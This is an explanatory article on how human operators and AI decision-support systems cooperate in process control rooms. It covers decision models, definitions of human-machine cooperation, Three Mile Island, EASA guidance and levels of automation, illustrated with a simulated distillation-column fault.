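# Cooperation between human supervisors and AI decision-support systems in process control rooms

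## High-level decisions in a process control room

Refineries, chemical works and power stations run day and night, and automatic controllers do almost all the moment-to-moment work of keeping flows, temperatures, levels and pressures steady. A small crew watches the process from a control room. The operator supervises the automated process, and the shift supervisor heads the crew. A decision-support system, or support system for short, is software that diagnoses faults, predicts what the process will do, advises the operator or proposes actions. Engineers have built such systems with artificial intelligence since the 1980s. The early ones were expert systems, which apply rules collected from human specialists. Later ones use models trained on data, and the newest are agents built on large language models.

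The operator and the support system deal with high-level decisions about diagnosis (what has gone wrong), goals (whether to protect output or equipment), plans (how to return the plant to normal) and mode of operation (whether to shut the plant down). An automatic controller makes routine adjustments, such as moving a valve slightly every minute.

Supervisory control means directing and monitoring a process that automatic controllers run, and stepping in when needed. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) compared it to the work of a manager who gives general instructions to a staff and gets summaries back. In the strict sense, a computer closes the control loop by measuring the process and acting on it without waiting for a person, who sets the computer's starting conditions and adjusts it now and then. The person repeats a cycle of five steps: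 planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening when necessary and learning from the result. The person makes small adjustments at short intervals while monitoring, but lessons feed back into planning much more slowly.

### The layers of a plant

*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) describes a simulated chemical plant built as a test bench for language-model agents. A reactor turns isopropanol into acetone and hydrogen, and a distillation column separates the acetone from the leftover isopropanol. The plant is hypothetical and its reaction chemistry is simplified, but its controls are arranged in the usual layers and are few enough to count.

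The lowest level consists of eight regulatory controllers. Once a minute, each compares one measurement with its target, the setpoint, and adjusts one flow or valve in proportion to the error and to the error accumulated over time. One of them holds the column's pressure by adjusting the flow of cooling water. When Vyas and Mercangöz made the cooling water 3 degrees warmer, this controller opened its valve from about 60% to 69%, and the pressure never deviated by more than 0.011 bar, so an operator would not have needed to act.

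Twenty-two alarms sit above the controllers, with thresholds that leave some margin before the protective limits. Alarms only provide information, so acknowledging one does not change the process. One broken pump can set off several alarms at once.

The last layer is the safety instrumented system, independent protective equipment that shuts down part of the plant when the process crosses a set limit. In the simulated plant, the system has eleven shutdown functions, six of which stop all production. These functions use the true state of the process rather than the controllers' instruments, so a faulty sensor cannot give both the controllers and the safety system wrong readings.

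The operator handles problems that are too large for the controllers to correct but have not yet caused the safety system to shut things down. For example, the operator must start the spare when a pump fails, or reduce throughput when a heat exchanger deteriorates. In the simulation, 18 of the 20 fault scenarios ended in a plant stop when nobody filled the operator's role. However, Vyas and Mercangöz chose the faults and deliberately made most of them last beyond the point at which the untended plant would trip, so this result is weak evidence of how often real plants need intervention to prevent a stop.

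Sheridan and Hennessy explained that in nuclear plants, electronic safeguards insert the control rods or inject coolant in extreme conditions, while people take the follow-up actions and manage the less threatening failures entirely. People were left with these tasks partly because engineers could not write down the goals and equations for situations outside the routine.

### A column that loses its cooling

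One fault from the simulated plant serves as the example throughout. Steam heats the bottom of the distillation column, and vapour rises through ten trays to the top, where a water-cooled condenser turns it back into liquid. The liquid collects in the reflux drum. Slightly more than half of it flows back down the column as reflux, which the separation needs, and the rest leaves as product.

Now the condenser's effectiveness falls to a fifth. Two balances, slightly simplified here, govern what follows:

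dP/dt = (V − F) / C

dM/dt = F − (R + D)

P is the pressure at the top of the column, V is the vapour arriving there, F is the rate at which it condenses, and C is a constant for how much vapour the space can absorb. M is the amount of liquid in the drum, R is the reflux, and D is the product drawn off. In normal operation, V equals F, and F equals R plus D, so P and M stay constant. When F collapses, the pressure rises from its normal 1.0 bar towards an automatic trip at 1.35 bar, and the drum begins to empty.

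The pressure controller opens the cooling-water valve, but in the model the available cooling is proportional to the valve opening times the effectiveness. Going from 60% to fully open therefore recovers only about a third of normal cooling, if temperatures stay the same. The top-tray temperature controller may make matters worse. Higher pressure raises the boiling point and warms the top tray, so this controller draws more reflux from a drum that is already running low.

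If nobody steps in, the simulated plant trips on low drum level about 13 minutes after the fault, before the pressure reaches its limit. An operator who watches only the pressure would therefore miss the variable that triggers the trip.

The four options are to cut the feed, cut the heat, restore the cooling or shut down. Cutting the heat lowers V and relieves the pressure, but V does not appear in the drum's balance, so the drum keeps emptying unless reflux or product falls too. This probably helps explain why none of the single actions that Vyas and Mercangöz tested on this fault, including changes to throughput and column temperatures, kept the plant within its limits. They did not rule out combinations of actions.

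### The decision ladder

Jens Rasmussen, an engineer at the Danish research establishment Risø, recorded power-station operators thinking aloud while they started up their plants. *Outlines of a Hybrid Model of the Process Plant Operator* (Rasmussen, 1976) reports that the operators voiced little reasoning, few instrument readings and hardly any planning, and mostly stated conclusions about the state of the plant and the next task. Rasmussen arranged these "states of knowledge" in the order a novice would have to follow to get from an alarm to an action. The diagram looks like a ladder, with one leg going up for analysis and one coming down for planning.

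In the condenser case, the climb begins with an alert, perhaps a high-pressure alarm. The operator observes that pressure is rising, the cooling valve is wide open and the drum level is falling, then identifies the state as a loss of condensation rather than too much boiling. The operator interprets the effect as a trip within minutes and a lost batch of production. At the top, the operator ranks the goals and decides whether keeping the column running is worth the risk. On the way down, the operator picks a target state, say half the normal feed, defines the change in operating conditions needed to reach it, plans the sequence of steps and carries them out.

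Skilled operators seldom work through every step of a decision. Some recognize a pattern on the screen directly as a system state, or even as a task, without piecing it together from separate readings. Others jump by association from one state of knowledge to a later one. For example, an operator doesn't need to weigh goals when a pump trips and a healthy spare is available. Such jumps save effort, and Rasmussen credited them with considerably increasing how much a person can handle.

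In *A Model of Human Decision Making in Complex Systems*, Rasmussen and Lind (1982) warned of "traps" when operators carry habits from familiar situations over to less familiar ones. For example, high column pressure may have meant warm cooling water on a hot afternoon nine times out of ten. An operator will then be used to letting the controller deal with it, and for the first 13 minutes that looks reasonable.

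The best evidence for this fixation comes from outside the control room. Start-up recordings held too little unfamiliar work to study, so Rasmussen turned to 40 recordings of electronics technicians tracing faults. The technicians kept to their usual search routines even where thinking carefully about the available information would have been quicker. Reviews of plant incidents supported the same conclusion. Rasmussen concluded that most operators are able to reason a case through, and that the usual problem is whether they will do so under working conditions. Rasmussen and Lind called the ladder a framework for mapping possible sequences, and it does not predict which one someone will follow. It is most useful for asking where a person or a machine entered the decision and what they skipped.

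### Why and how: the means-ends hierarchy

The ladder gives the steps of a decision. Rasmussen and Lind paired it with a description of the plant at five levels of abstraction:

1. Functional purpose: what the plant is for, including production targets and safety limits.
2. Abstract function: flows and balances of mass, energy and information.
3. Generalised function: standard processes such as heat transfer and control loops.
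4. Physical function: what particular pieces of equipment do, mechanically, electrically or chemically.
5. Physical form: what the equipment looks like and where it is.

At any level, the operator can look to the level above for why a function is needed and to the level below for how it is carried out. Water runs through the condenser to carry heat out of the vapour, which keeps the column's energy and mass in balance so that the plant can make acetone without rupturing equipment. At the lower levels, the operator finds the pump, valve and tubes that remove the heat, and finally their location in the plant, where someone can inspect them. Faults spread upwards through the levels, from a blocked tube to a missed production target, while the purpose at the top provides the reasons for the functions below it.

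The four choices in the condenser case sit at different places in both schemes.

| Choice | Question on the ladder | Level in the hierarchy | Effect and price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down | Which goal to choose? | Functional purpose | Ends the danger of high pressure and gives up production |
| Cut the feed | Which change in operating conditions? | Abstract function (mass balance) | Leaves less to boil, after a lag, and lowers output |
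| Cut the heat | Which change in operating conditions? | Abstract function (energy balance) | Reduces vapour sooner, but more acetone leaves with the bottom product |
| Restore the cooling | What lies behind? Then, how to do it? | Physical function and form | Removes the fault, if someone finds it in time |

*Decision Support in Supervisory Control of High-Risk Industrial Systems* (Rasmussen and Goodstein, 1987) says that attention in an emergency generally runs from the top down. The operator first considers whether the whole plant should move to a safer mode, such as standby or shutdown, then whether other equipment or functions can make up for the loss, and only then looks for the root cause. For the column, this means deciding whether to shut down before sending anyone to inspect the cooling-water pump. The drawback is that a complete fix requires finding the cause, and an operator who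 does not know the cause cannot tell whether cooling will be back in two minutes or two days. Rasmussen and Goodstein's ranking explicitly leaves out whatever knowledge of the cause might add to understanding the situation.

*Making Sense of the Abstraction Hierarchy in the Power Plant Domain*, a later paper, uses examples from power plants to argue that the hierarchy has both methodological and conceptual problems. The hierarchy works well enough for sorting four choices at a distillation column, but a designer who wants to generate displays from it needs sharper definitions of the levels.

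### The designer who is not in the room

Long before the fault, designers decided that the column should trip at 1.35 bar. They also decided that the trip should stop the feed, the reactor's heating and outlet, and the steam, and open the cooling water fully. The designers are not there when the fault happens. Rasmussen and Goodstein therefore counted three decision-makers in supervisory control: the designer, the operator and the automatic control system, with the designer's choices built into the automation and the operator's training.

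Designers cannot foresee every disturbance, so they need what Rasmussen and Goodstein call a "representative on site". Operators are commonly seen as carrying out procedures, but an operator who handles an event nobody planned for is finishing the design for that situation. Written procedures sort accidents into a few types, such as large or small leaks, while real events vary much more, and the equipment available depends on maintenance and past repair errors. Rasmussen and Goodstein concluded that operators who follow instructions strictly as orders will be unreliable, and that instructions are better understood as recommended practice to adapt.

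Finishing a design requires knowing what it was for. Manuals explain how equipment works, but the reasons for choosing it, or for setting a limit where it is, seldom reach the control room. They stay implicit in company habits or in the preferences of an engineer who has since changed posts, and plant owners who ask their suppliers may find that somebody has to search for the minutes of old project meetings. This hardly matters in a small plant, where operators see the effects of most functions often enough to work out the reasons, but some functions in a large plant exist only for rare events. Not knowing the reasons is most dangerous when an operator has to judge whether to override a protective interlock. Designers who do not fully trust their own automation make this judgment harder by asking operators to check that it has acted properly and to step in if it has not.

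One response is to plan more in advance, leaving less to the person on site. Rasmussen and Goodstein objected that stored answers tend to be trivial for frequent events and wrong for rare ones, and that operators then lose confidence in them. They wanted designers to give operators their models of the plant and the computing power to apply them to live measurements. They argued from engineering experience and reported no experiment, and they granted that real systems would have to combine both approaches. There are many other ways to split the decision among the parties.

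### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partially melted down in the most serious accident in the history of American commercial nuclear power. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* describes the sequence. The pumps that fed water to the steam generators failed, and the turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically, as intended. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, and a relief valve opened to lower it. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped as steam while the control room instruments indicated that the valve was closed.

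No instrument measured the water level over the core. The crew inferred it from the level in another vessel, the pressurizer, which was high. They feared that the pressurizer would fill completely, so they cut back the emergency cooling water, and the core overheated. In terms of the ladder, they acted sensibly on a state they had misidentified. The small releases of radioactivity had no detectable effect on health, but the NRC later required changes in operator training and staffing, followed by better instrumentation and controls.

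The same problem led to demand for help with the decisions themselves. Rasmussen and Goodstein noted that, after the accident, many in the industry favoured procedures that start from symptoms, so that the crew can act without first naming the event. Others turned to computers. In *Coping with complexity*, Rasmussen and Lind (1981) proposed that a computer combine the plant's many measurements into information at different levels of abstraction to help operators during disturbances.

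In *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, Sheridan (1984) reported plans to put expert systems into nuclear power plants. Earlier expert systems had been used for medical diagnosis and geological prospecting, where users do not have to act before a process reaches a trip limit. In Sheridan's scheme, the operator asks the decision aid questions and receives answers or advice, while control of the process runs through a separate channel. The aid contains its own model of the plant and receives its own selection of measurements, which may differ from those on the operator's screen.

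## What counts as cooperation between an operator and a machine

A decision aid like the one in Sheridan's scheme answers an operator's questions, but so does a reference book. Researchers who study cooperation need a way to tell a partner from a good tool. An influential definition comes from Jean-Michel Hoc, a French cognitive psychologist, and Patrick Millot, an engineer at the University of Valenciennes. Millot and Lemoine (1998), in *An attempt for generic concepts toward human-machine cooperation*, give it as two conditions on a pair of agents, either of which may be a person or a machine:

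1. Each agent pursues goals and can interfere with the other's goals, resources or procedures.
2. Each agent tries to detect and process this interference so as to make the other's activities easier.

Much of the work behind the definition took place in air traffic control, where support systems help controllers keep aircraft apart. The definition also applies to process plants because its wording is not specific to aircraft. Findings about how well particular systems worked are harder to apply to plants, because a controller handles many separate aircraft, while an operator handles one process whose parts exchange material and heat.

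### Goals and interference

An operator and a machine can cooperate without sharing a goal. *Joining the blunt and the pointy end of the spear* (Flemisch, Abbink and colleagues, 2019) quotes a dictionary definition of cooperation as working together towards common goals. Hoc and Millot do not require common goals, so an operator who is protecting equipment can cooperate with a program that maximises output.

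Guiost, Debernard and colleagues point out in *Towards a Multi-sector cooperation in Air-Traffic Control* that the goals in question are those of the task at hand, not the overall objectives of the process. When the condenser in the simulated plant fails, everything in the control system still serves the production of acetone. But for the next ten minutes, the operator's goal may be to keep liquid in the reflux drum, while the top-tray temperature controller works to return the tray to its setpoint.

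Interference is any effect of one agent's activity on the other's, whether it helps or hinders. In *Toward Cooperative and Human Error-Tolerant Systems*, Millot and Vanderhaegen count a shared goal or subgoal as positive interference, and a conflict of goals or competition for a resource as negative. The liquid in the drum is such a resource, because the temperature controller draws on it for reflux just when the operator needs it to stay there. If the operator then cuts the heat, less vapour reaches the condenser and the pressure controller comes closer to its setpoint, which is positive interference. Procedures can also conflict. If a program starts a spare pump while an operator is halfway through the written steps for starting it, the remaining steps no longer match the state of the plant.

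Two agents whose activities never affect each other have nothing to cooperate about and work in parallel. This is rare in a plant because the units are coupled and almost any device with a display competes for the operator's attention.

### Handling the interference

A machine cooperates with an operator only if it detects that its activity affects the operator's, or the other way round, and changes what it does as a result. A machine that helps by chance does not qualify. A cooperative version of the temperature controller would detect that the operator was trying to hold the drum level, stop increasing the reflux, and display a message that the top tray will stay warm for now.

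The word "tries" means that cooperation does not require success. An operator and a support system can cooperate well and still lose control of the column, and two agents that ignore each other may succeed by luck. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether cooperation improves results.

The word "each" is more problematic because it also makes the operator responsible for easing the machine's work. Operators do this when they record that a spare pump is out for maintenance, so that a diagnostic program will not recommend it. But this takes time, and a design that depends on it adds work when operators have the least time for it. Hoc concedes in his own 1996 version, which Guiost and colleagues reproduce, that the symmetry "can be only partly satisfied".

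That earlier version also has a different purpose clause, which allows the agents to manage interference to benefit the common task, if there is one, as well as each other's activities. For example, an operator who overrules a mistaken adviser does not help the adviser's activity but may save the common task.

### Know-how, know-how-to-cooperate and need-to-cooperate

Millot and Vanderhaegen turned the definition into a list of capacities that an agent needs.

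Know-how is an agent's ability to solve the problem alone. It includes knowledge and reasoning, as well as the sensors and control devices that connect the agent to the process. In SPECTRA, an air traffic control simulator at Valenciennes, the support system could detect every conflict between aircraft but resolve only those involving two aircraft. A comparable program in a plant might be able to identify any single failed component but not two that fail together.

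Know-how-to-cooperate has two parts, which Millot and Vanderhaegen call managing interference and facilitating goals. Managing interference requires coordination, such as leaving the feed valve alone while the operator is using it. Facilitating goals requires what they call generous behaviour. In the condenser case, a program might calculate, before the operator asks, how many minutes the drum will last at each feed rate. Flemisch and colleagues add that an agent with this capacity builds a model of its partner, which it needs to identify common goals.

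Need-to-cooperate covers the reasons for involving a partner. An operator may lack the knowledge to deal with an unfamiliar fault, or may know how to handle fifteen active alarms but not have the time. Millot and Vanderhaegen also include motivation, which in their account covers self-confidence and trust in the partner. Motivation fits people better than machines. In one version of SPECTRA, the controllers decided when to hand over a conflict. In another, the software estimated how complex the traffic was and reallocated conflicts accordingly. The machine's need-to-cooperate in that second version was a calculation of the demand on the human and included nothing like motivation.

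An agent can also make errors in any of these capacities. A program that overestimates how busy the operator is may withhold a message the operator needs. This would be an error of know-how-to-cooperate, even if the diagnosis in the message is correct.

Some evidence suggests that know-how is not enough for cooperation. Guiost and colleagues report that controllers using the second version of SPECTRA sometimes had difficulty solving conflicts because their strategies were at odds with the ones the system proposed. Millot and Lemoine evaluated vertical structures, where the machine only advises, and horizontal structures, where the human and machine share out tasks. They concluded that the choice of structure does not by itself produce real cooperation.

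### Augmentative, debative and integrative work

Researchers on human-machine cooperation took a classification of the ways partners combine their efforts from *Cooperative work* (Schmidt, 1991), a study of how people work together. Guiost and colleagues explain the three forms in this classification by whether the partners have the same abilities and what they do with them.

In augmentative work, the partners have the same abilities and split a job that is too big for either alone. For example, if a brief power failure sets off most of the simulated plant's 22 alarms, the operator checks the alarms on the column while the support system does the same for the reactor.

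In debative work, partners with the same abilities tackle the same problem and compare results. For example, the operator attributes rising column pressure to too much boiling, the support system attributes it to a loss of condensation, and the operator checks the cooling-water valve because they disagree. Comparing results helps only if the partners can be wrong independently. At Three Mile Island, a program that relied on the same false valve indication as the crew could easily have agreed with them.

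In integrative work, partners with different abilities each do the part they are suited to. For example, the operator decides that keeping a column running at half feed is worth the risk, and the software calculates how fast the feed, steam and reflux can come down without crossing a limit.

Real systems mix the forms of cooperation, so the classification works better for a single step than for a whole system. Guiost and colleagues describe STAR, an air traffic control system that shares a display, called a common work space, with the controllers. They class the cooperation as augmentative when both sides post information, debative when STAR completes a controller's description of a conflict, and integrative when the controller picks a strategy and STAR calculates a trajectory to match. The labels fit loosely, since debative work by definition involves equal abilities and STAR cannot make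 strategic decisions.

### Five hard cases

The definition should help classify the devices in a control room. The table shows the results for five of them in their usual form and covers only the machine's side of the relationship.

| Machine | Pursues a goal | Can interfere with the operator | Detects the interference | Handles it to ease the operator's work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | No | Yes, by taking attention | No | No |
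| Safety interlock | Yes, a safe state | Yes, by stopping equipment | No | No |
| Set-point optimiser | Yes, profit or output | Yes, by moving targets | No | No |
| Diagnostic adviser | Yes, an explanation that fits the readings | Yes, by changing the operator's mind | Only if it follows the operator's own reasoning | Only if it adapts its advice to that reasoning |
| Language-model agent that revises its plan on objection | Yes, the goal in its instructions | Yes, through its plan | Only when the operator points it out | Often, but not reliably |

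An alarm only provides information, so it pursues no goal. It also cannot detect that the operator is already dealing with the problem. Engineers can make the operator's work easier by suppressing the secondary alarms that follow from one broken pump, but in that case the engineers have managed the interference in advance.

The safety interlock does not count as cooperating with the operator because it responds to the process and takes no account of the operator's plans. It will stop the column at 1.35 bar even if the operator is a minute away from restoring the cooling. It is designed this way because an operator who has misread the situation could prevent a cooperative interlock from acting, and the interlock exists partly to guard against such mistakes.

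A set-point optimiser calculates profitable targets and passes them to the regulatory controllers. If the operator cuts the feed to protect the column, a simple optimiser will raise it again to use the spare capacity. Operators usually deal with this by entering limits or switching the optimiser off, so they manage all the interference themselves. The optimiser would begin to count as cooperating if it treated a manual cut as a sign of trouble, held its targets and displayed the reason.

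Among the older systems, diagnostic advisers are the hardest to classify. An adviser that prints the same ranked list of causes whatever the operator is doing makes the work easier, but it detects nothing about the operator. If the operator enters a diagnosis of excess boiling and the adviser highlights the wide-open cooling valve, which does not fit that diagnosis, the adviser meets the definition because it has found a conflict between the operator's diagnosis and its own and given the operator a way to resolve it.

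The language-model agent looks like the most obvious cooperator, but it may rely on the operator to detect interference. For example, it might propose cutting the heat to relieve the pressure, and add a cut in the product flow only after the operator objects that the drum will go on emptying. A better test is for the operator to reduce the feed without telling the agent. If the agent keeps planning for full throughput, it has missed the interference.

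Revising a plan does not always help, either. An agent that drops a sound plan because of a mistaken objection makes the operator's work easier at first but harder later. Hoc's reference to the common task is a reason to count this as a failure. The later wording mentions only the other agent's activities, so under it the revision could count as cooperation.

### Can a machine have goals?

Some readers will object that none of these machines has goals. The pressure setpoint of 1.0 bar at the top of the column is a goal of the engineers who typed it into the controller. A machine does not care whether the operator has an easy shift, and it cannot help anyone in the ordinary sense if it does not care about people.

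The usual reply is to define goals and help by what a system does, leaving aside its inner life. A system has a goal in this sense if it acts to bring about some state and corrects for disturbances along the way. The simulated plant's pressure controller corrected for a disturbance when it opened its valve further to make up for warmer cooling water. A system helps if it adjusts to what its partner is doing in a way that reduces the partner's work. An engineer can check both conditions by observing the system's behavior.

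EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, makes a similar compromise in its 2024 guidance on machine learning. It acknowledges in a note that AI-based systems represent a situation without being aware of it, but still uses the term "shared situation awareness" for ease of reading.

The functional reply is good enough for designing equipment, but it counts every control loop as having a goal. Nearly all the distinctions in the table therefore depend on whether a system detects and handles interference. The functional reply also doesn't change who is responsible. EASA's guidance allows a system to choose and carry out actions under human oversight, but holds the human accountable for the operation throughout.

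### One system or two agents

In 1983, Erik Hollnagel and David Woods proposed treating human and machine together as one cognitive system, meaning a system that uses knowledge about itself and its surroundings to plan and modify its actions. Engineers now call such a pair a joint cognitive system. Operators have a mental model of the machine, and designers build an image of the operator into the machine, for example by assuming how fast someone can read an alarm list. Hollnagel and Woods wanted designers to match that image to the way operators think.

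On this view, the test in the failing condenser case is whether the operator and equipment together catch the falling drum level in time. A plain low-level alarm fails most of the Hoc-Millot conditions but may still be what the joint system lacks. The argument over machine goals also matters less, because the goals belong to the pair. However, a designer can learn little from a bad result about which part to change. Hoc and Millot's conditions are more useful for that, because designers can turn them into specific software functions, such as comparing the operator's latest actions with the program's current plan. A designer can reasonably use the joint system to judge the outcome and the two-agent definition to specify the software.

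Flemisch and colleagues trace the word "cooperation" in this field partly to Hollnagel and Woods, and doubt that it can be defined crisply. They treat cooperation as a cluster of attributes, following Wittgenstein's argument that no set of strict conditions can define "game". The attributes include compatible goals and values, abilities and intentions that each side can predict, and ways to pass control back and forth and settle conflicts. This approach handles differences of degree well. For example, an optimiser that accepts limits from the operator is more cooperative than one that does not, even though both fail Hoc and Millot's conditions. But the list has no weights and no stated minimum, so it can't be used to settle disputed cases.

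They also distinguish cooperation from shared control, in which two agents act on the same thing at once. An operator and an optimiser that both adjust the feed share control of it, but they can do so without cooperating.

### Two research traditions

The idea of a machine as a cooperating agent draws on two lines of research. Distributed artificial intelligence studies groups of programs that each hold part of the knowledge or resources needed to solve a problem. Human engineering studies people at work and designs tools to assist them. Researchers have applied both to air traffic control, and the two approaches lead to quite different designs.

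In distributed artificial intelligence, the designer writes all the agents and can give them a common language and rules for resolving conflicts. One program might announce a task, receive bids from the others and award it to the best bidder. Three programs controlling the feed, steam and reflux could negotiate over the liquid in the drum this way in a fraction of a second. Symmetry is easy to achieve because every agent can follow the same rules.

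In human engineering, one of the agents is an existing operator, whom the engineer cannot redesign. Every bid the operator makes or reads also takes attention, so engineers begin by observing how operators work. Before building the display that STAR shares with controllers, the researchers ran an experiment to record the controllers' thinking and coded it step by step.

A designer can test a group of programs against thousands of simulated faults, but learns little about whether an operator could follow what the programs do. Designers can learn this from experiments with people, but those are slow and small. SPECTRA's experiment, for example, involved 15 controllers, six of them inexperienced.

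A control room with several programs needs both kinds of knowledge. If the feed and steam programs resolve a conflict between their goals and display a single plan, the operator has less to read but cannot see that there was a conflict or which goal took priority.

### Cooperation and collaboration in aviation guidance

EASA uses "cooperation" in a narrower sense. In its guidance, the agency sorts AI applications into levels. At Level 1, the system assists the user, who makes every decision and carries out every action. At Level 2, which EASA calls human-AI teaming, the system can also select and carry out actions while the user oversees it and can override it at any time.

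Level 2 has two grades. In cooperation (Level 2A), the system helps users achieve their own goals. It follows a division of tasks fixed in advance and gives feedback on its decisions and actions, without needing a shared understanding of the situation. In collaboration (Level 2B), user and system work together towards a predefined shared goal. They have to communicate, share their understanding of the situation, and adjust strategies and the division of tasks in real time.

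EASA (2026) kept this distinction in a paper for a September 2026 conference, describing Level 2 in the same two terms. The proposed new issue of the guidance, on which EASA (2026) invited comments until August, adds material on more autonomous systems at Level 3. These documents set no rules for refineries or chemical works, but their vocabulary can be used there.

Second-hand accounts of the distinction are worth checking against EASA's text. Drogoul and Palanque (2024), in *Collaboration with Automation*, describe what EASA calls cooperation as humans and AI working together with distinct goals, but EASA mentions only the user's goal, which the system serves. An optimiser pursuing profit while the operator guards the equipment would count as cooperation under their paraphrase but not under EASA's definition.

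EASA's terms also differ from Hoc and Millot's. A Level 2A system could do its fixed share of the tasks without ever detecting interference, so EASA could class it as cooperative when Hoc and Millot would not. Level 2B is closer to their definition, although it requires a shared goal and theirs does not. The adviser that highlights the open cooling valve meets their conditions on the machine's side, but because it leaves all decisions and actions to the operator, EASA would put it at Level 1, which is below teaming.

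EASA's example of collaboration is a descending aircraft in which the AI-based system manages speed with the throttle and airbrakes while the pilot manages attitude and trim. No task may belong to both at the same time, so they do not compete for the same control. They can still interfere with each other, because lowering the nose makes the aircraft speed up. Similarly, if the operator of a distillation column controls the feed and a program controls the heat, each has a separate valve, but both affect how much vapour reaches the condenser.

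## How the decision is divided between operator and machine

Designers divide tasks between the operator and the program. For example, an operator might control a column's feed while a program controls its heat. Designers can fix this division when they build the plant or let tasks change hands during a shift. They also have to decide whose choice prevails when the operator and the program disagree.

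### Vertical and horizontal structures

Millot and Vanderhaegen describe two basic arrangements. In a vertical structure, the operator makes every decision, and the machine gives advice on request but cannot move any valves itself. If the condenser fails, for example, the operator might ask a program how far the feed must fall to save the column, and then decide whether to make the cut.

In a horizontal structure, operator and machine are at the same level, and each decides and acts on its own tasks. The machine's output goes straight to the control system, so the machine has to keep up with the process. When their tasks interfere, a task allocator distributes the work between them. Someone or something has to run the allocator, so even a horizontal structure has a level above the two partners.

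*Cooperation between Humans and Machines* (Lemoine, Debernard and colleagues, 1996) divides vertical cooperation further by the kind of help the machine gives. A program can guide operators to find a solution themselves, which maintains their knowledge of the process. But the program then has to follow the operator's reasoning, and the exchange can take too long for an emergency. Alternatively, the program can propose a finished solution when stress or lack of time might prevent the operator from finding one. Operators sometimes reject such proposals, so the program needs a way to justify its reasoning quickly. Researchers at Valenciennes built a display for this purpose into an expert system for a simulated power plant.

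A horizontal structure relieves an overloaded operator more than a vertical one, because the machine carries its tasks through to action. In a vertical structure, the operator still has to ask for the machine's advice, read it and judge it. But a wrong diagnosis does no damage there until the operator acts on it, whereas a machine that controls its own valves in a horizontal structure can act on its mistakes immediately.

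Designers can combine vertical and horizontal structures by breaking a task into levels of abstraction and choosing a structure for each. In the condenser case, the decision whether to shut down could be vertical. The program would estimate the minutes left before a trip, and the operator would decide. If the operator chose to run at half feed, the change could be horizontal, with the operator reducing the feed while the program adjusts steam and reflux. The search for the cause could be vertical again, with the program ranking likely faults and the operator sending someone to inspect the pump.

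The levels remain connected, however. If the program cannot reduce the steam far enough, the plan to run at half feed may no longer work, and the operator needs to know before the drum runs dry.

### Levels of automation

In 1951, a committee of the US National Research Council prepared for a national air traffic control system by listing what people do better and what machines do better. *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014) reports the criticism that such lists encouraged engineers to look for places where a machine could replace a person. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank later drew up a scale of levels of automation, which ranks systems by how much the machine does. Its familiar form has ten steps, applied here to cutting the feed after the condenser fails.

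| Level | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The operator works out the response and makes the cut without help |
| 2 | The computer lists all the options |
| 3 | The computer narrows the list to a few |
| 4 | The computer suggests one option, cutting the feed to half |
| 5 | The computer makes the cut if the operator approves |
| 6 | The computer makes the cut unless the operator vetoes it within a set time |
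| 7 | The computer makes the cut and then informs the operator |
| 8 | The computer makes the cut and informs the operator only if asked |
| 9 | The computer makes the cut and its program determines whether to inform the operator |
| 10 | The computer acts alone and takes no account of the operator |

A single number describes a whole control room poorly. In the simulated plant, the safety instrumented system works at about level 7, since it acts and an alarm follows, while the diagnosis of an unfamiliar fault may be at level 1. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) applies the scale separately to acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. Its aim is to provide an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. A support system might calculate the column's mass balance unprompted,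 leave the choice of response to the operator, then carry it out automatically. It would rank high on analysis and action but low on decision.

The refined scale still mostly records who has authority. Cummings notes the objection that such scales focus on exclusive roles and neglect collaboration between people and computers. For example, two advisory systems can both be at level 4 even though only one checks its suggestion against the operator's diagnosis. Level 6 similarly doesn't account for how much time the operator needs. Sixty seconds may be plenty for vetoing a change to one pump but far too short for judging a new plan for the column. The scale also gives no rule for moving between levels during a disturbance. EE World Online's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* describes a journal special issue that opens with David Kaber's paper on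 the assumptions behind these frameworks.

Cummings nevertheless defends the scales, arguing that nobody meant them as rigid design criteria and that they gave engineers with no training in human factors a way to picture the options and argue about them. Her own proposal starts from the behaviour a task requires. It takes Rasmussen's distinction between practised skills, rules and reasoning from knowledge, and adds expertise as a fourth category. Machines do best at skills and rules when uncertainty is low and sensors are reliable, and the human share should grow as uncertainty rises. By this reasoning, much of a process plant suits automation because engineers know the rules for adjusting it and can measure its state well.

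But uncertainty can rise without anyone noticing. At Three Mile Island, the relief valve appeared closed, so a designer following Cummings's advice would have had no reason at that moment to shift work from the machine to the crew. Her approach is more useful for deciding in advance which tasks to automate than for deciding during a fault whether to keep them automated.

### Dividing the work with the designer

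Rasmussen and Goodstein counted the absent designer as a decision-maker and described three ways to divide a decision. The designer can take over a separate sub-goal, analyse part of the decision in advance, or give the operator tools for working it out on the spot. The choice depends on how reliable the response must be, who has the necessary models and computing power, and who has access to data on the plant's actual state.

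One way to divide the decision is to give the designer and the operator separate sub-goals. Some events develop too fast or have consequences too serious to leave to people. The designer analyses a representative set of these events, finds measurements that identify each one, and automates a response such as a shutdown. The operator gets an early warning and tries to keep production going within the limits of the automatic protection. In the simulated column, the designer's goal is to keep the pressure below 1.35 bar, and the operator's is to keep making acetone. In principle, responsibilities are clear and neither party needs to know the other's reasoning. But they are no longer separate if the designer also asks the operator to check that the protection has worked, because the two then share one decision.

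**Instructions analysed in advance.** The designer and the operator work on different stages of the same decision. Symptoms vary too much for the designer to predict, so the operator diagnoses the event, which is the first leg of the decision ladder. The operator then looks up the matching category in the instructions, which supply the priorities and the plan that the designer prepared for the second leg.

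For the column, a procedure headed "loss of condenser cooling" might tell the operator to halve the feed and reduce the steam. Operators have to adapt such instructions to their actual equipment, so in practice the decision is joint under this division too.

In **interactive decision-making**, the arrangement Rasmussen and Goodstein preferred, the computer applies the designer's models to live data. It checks whether the sensors agree with one another, whether equipment is performing to specification, and whether mass and energy balance. It also uses data from routine operation to establish what is normal. When the condenser fails, such a system could show that less liquid is entering the reflux drum than leaving it and that the cooling circuit is removing too little heat. It would locate the disturbance by function, even if no designer had foreseen this fault.

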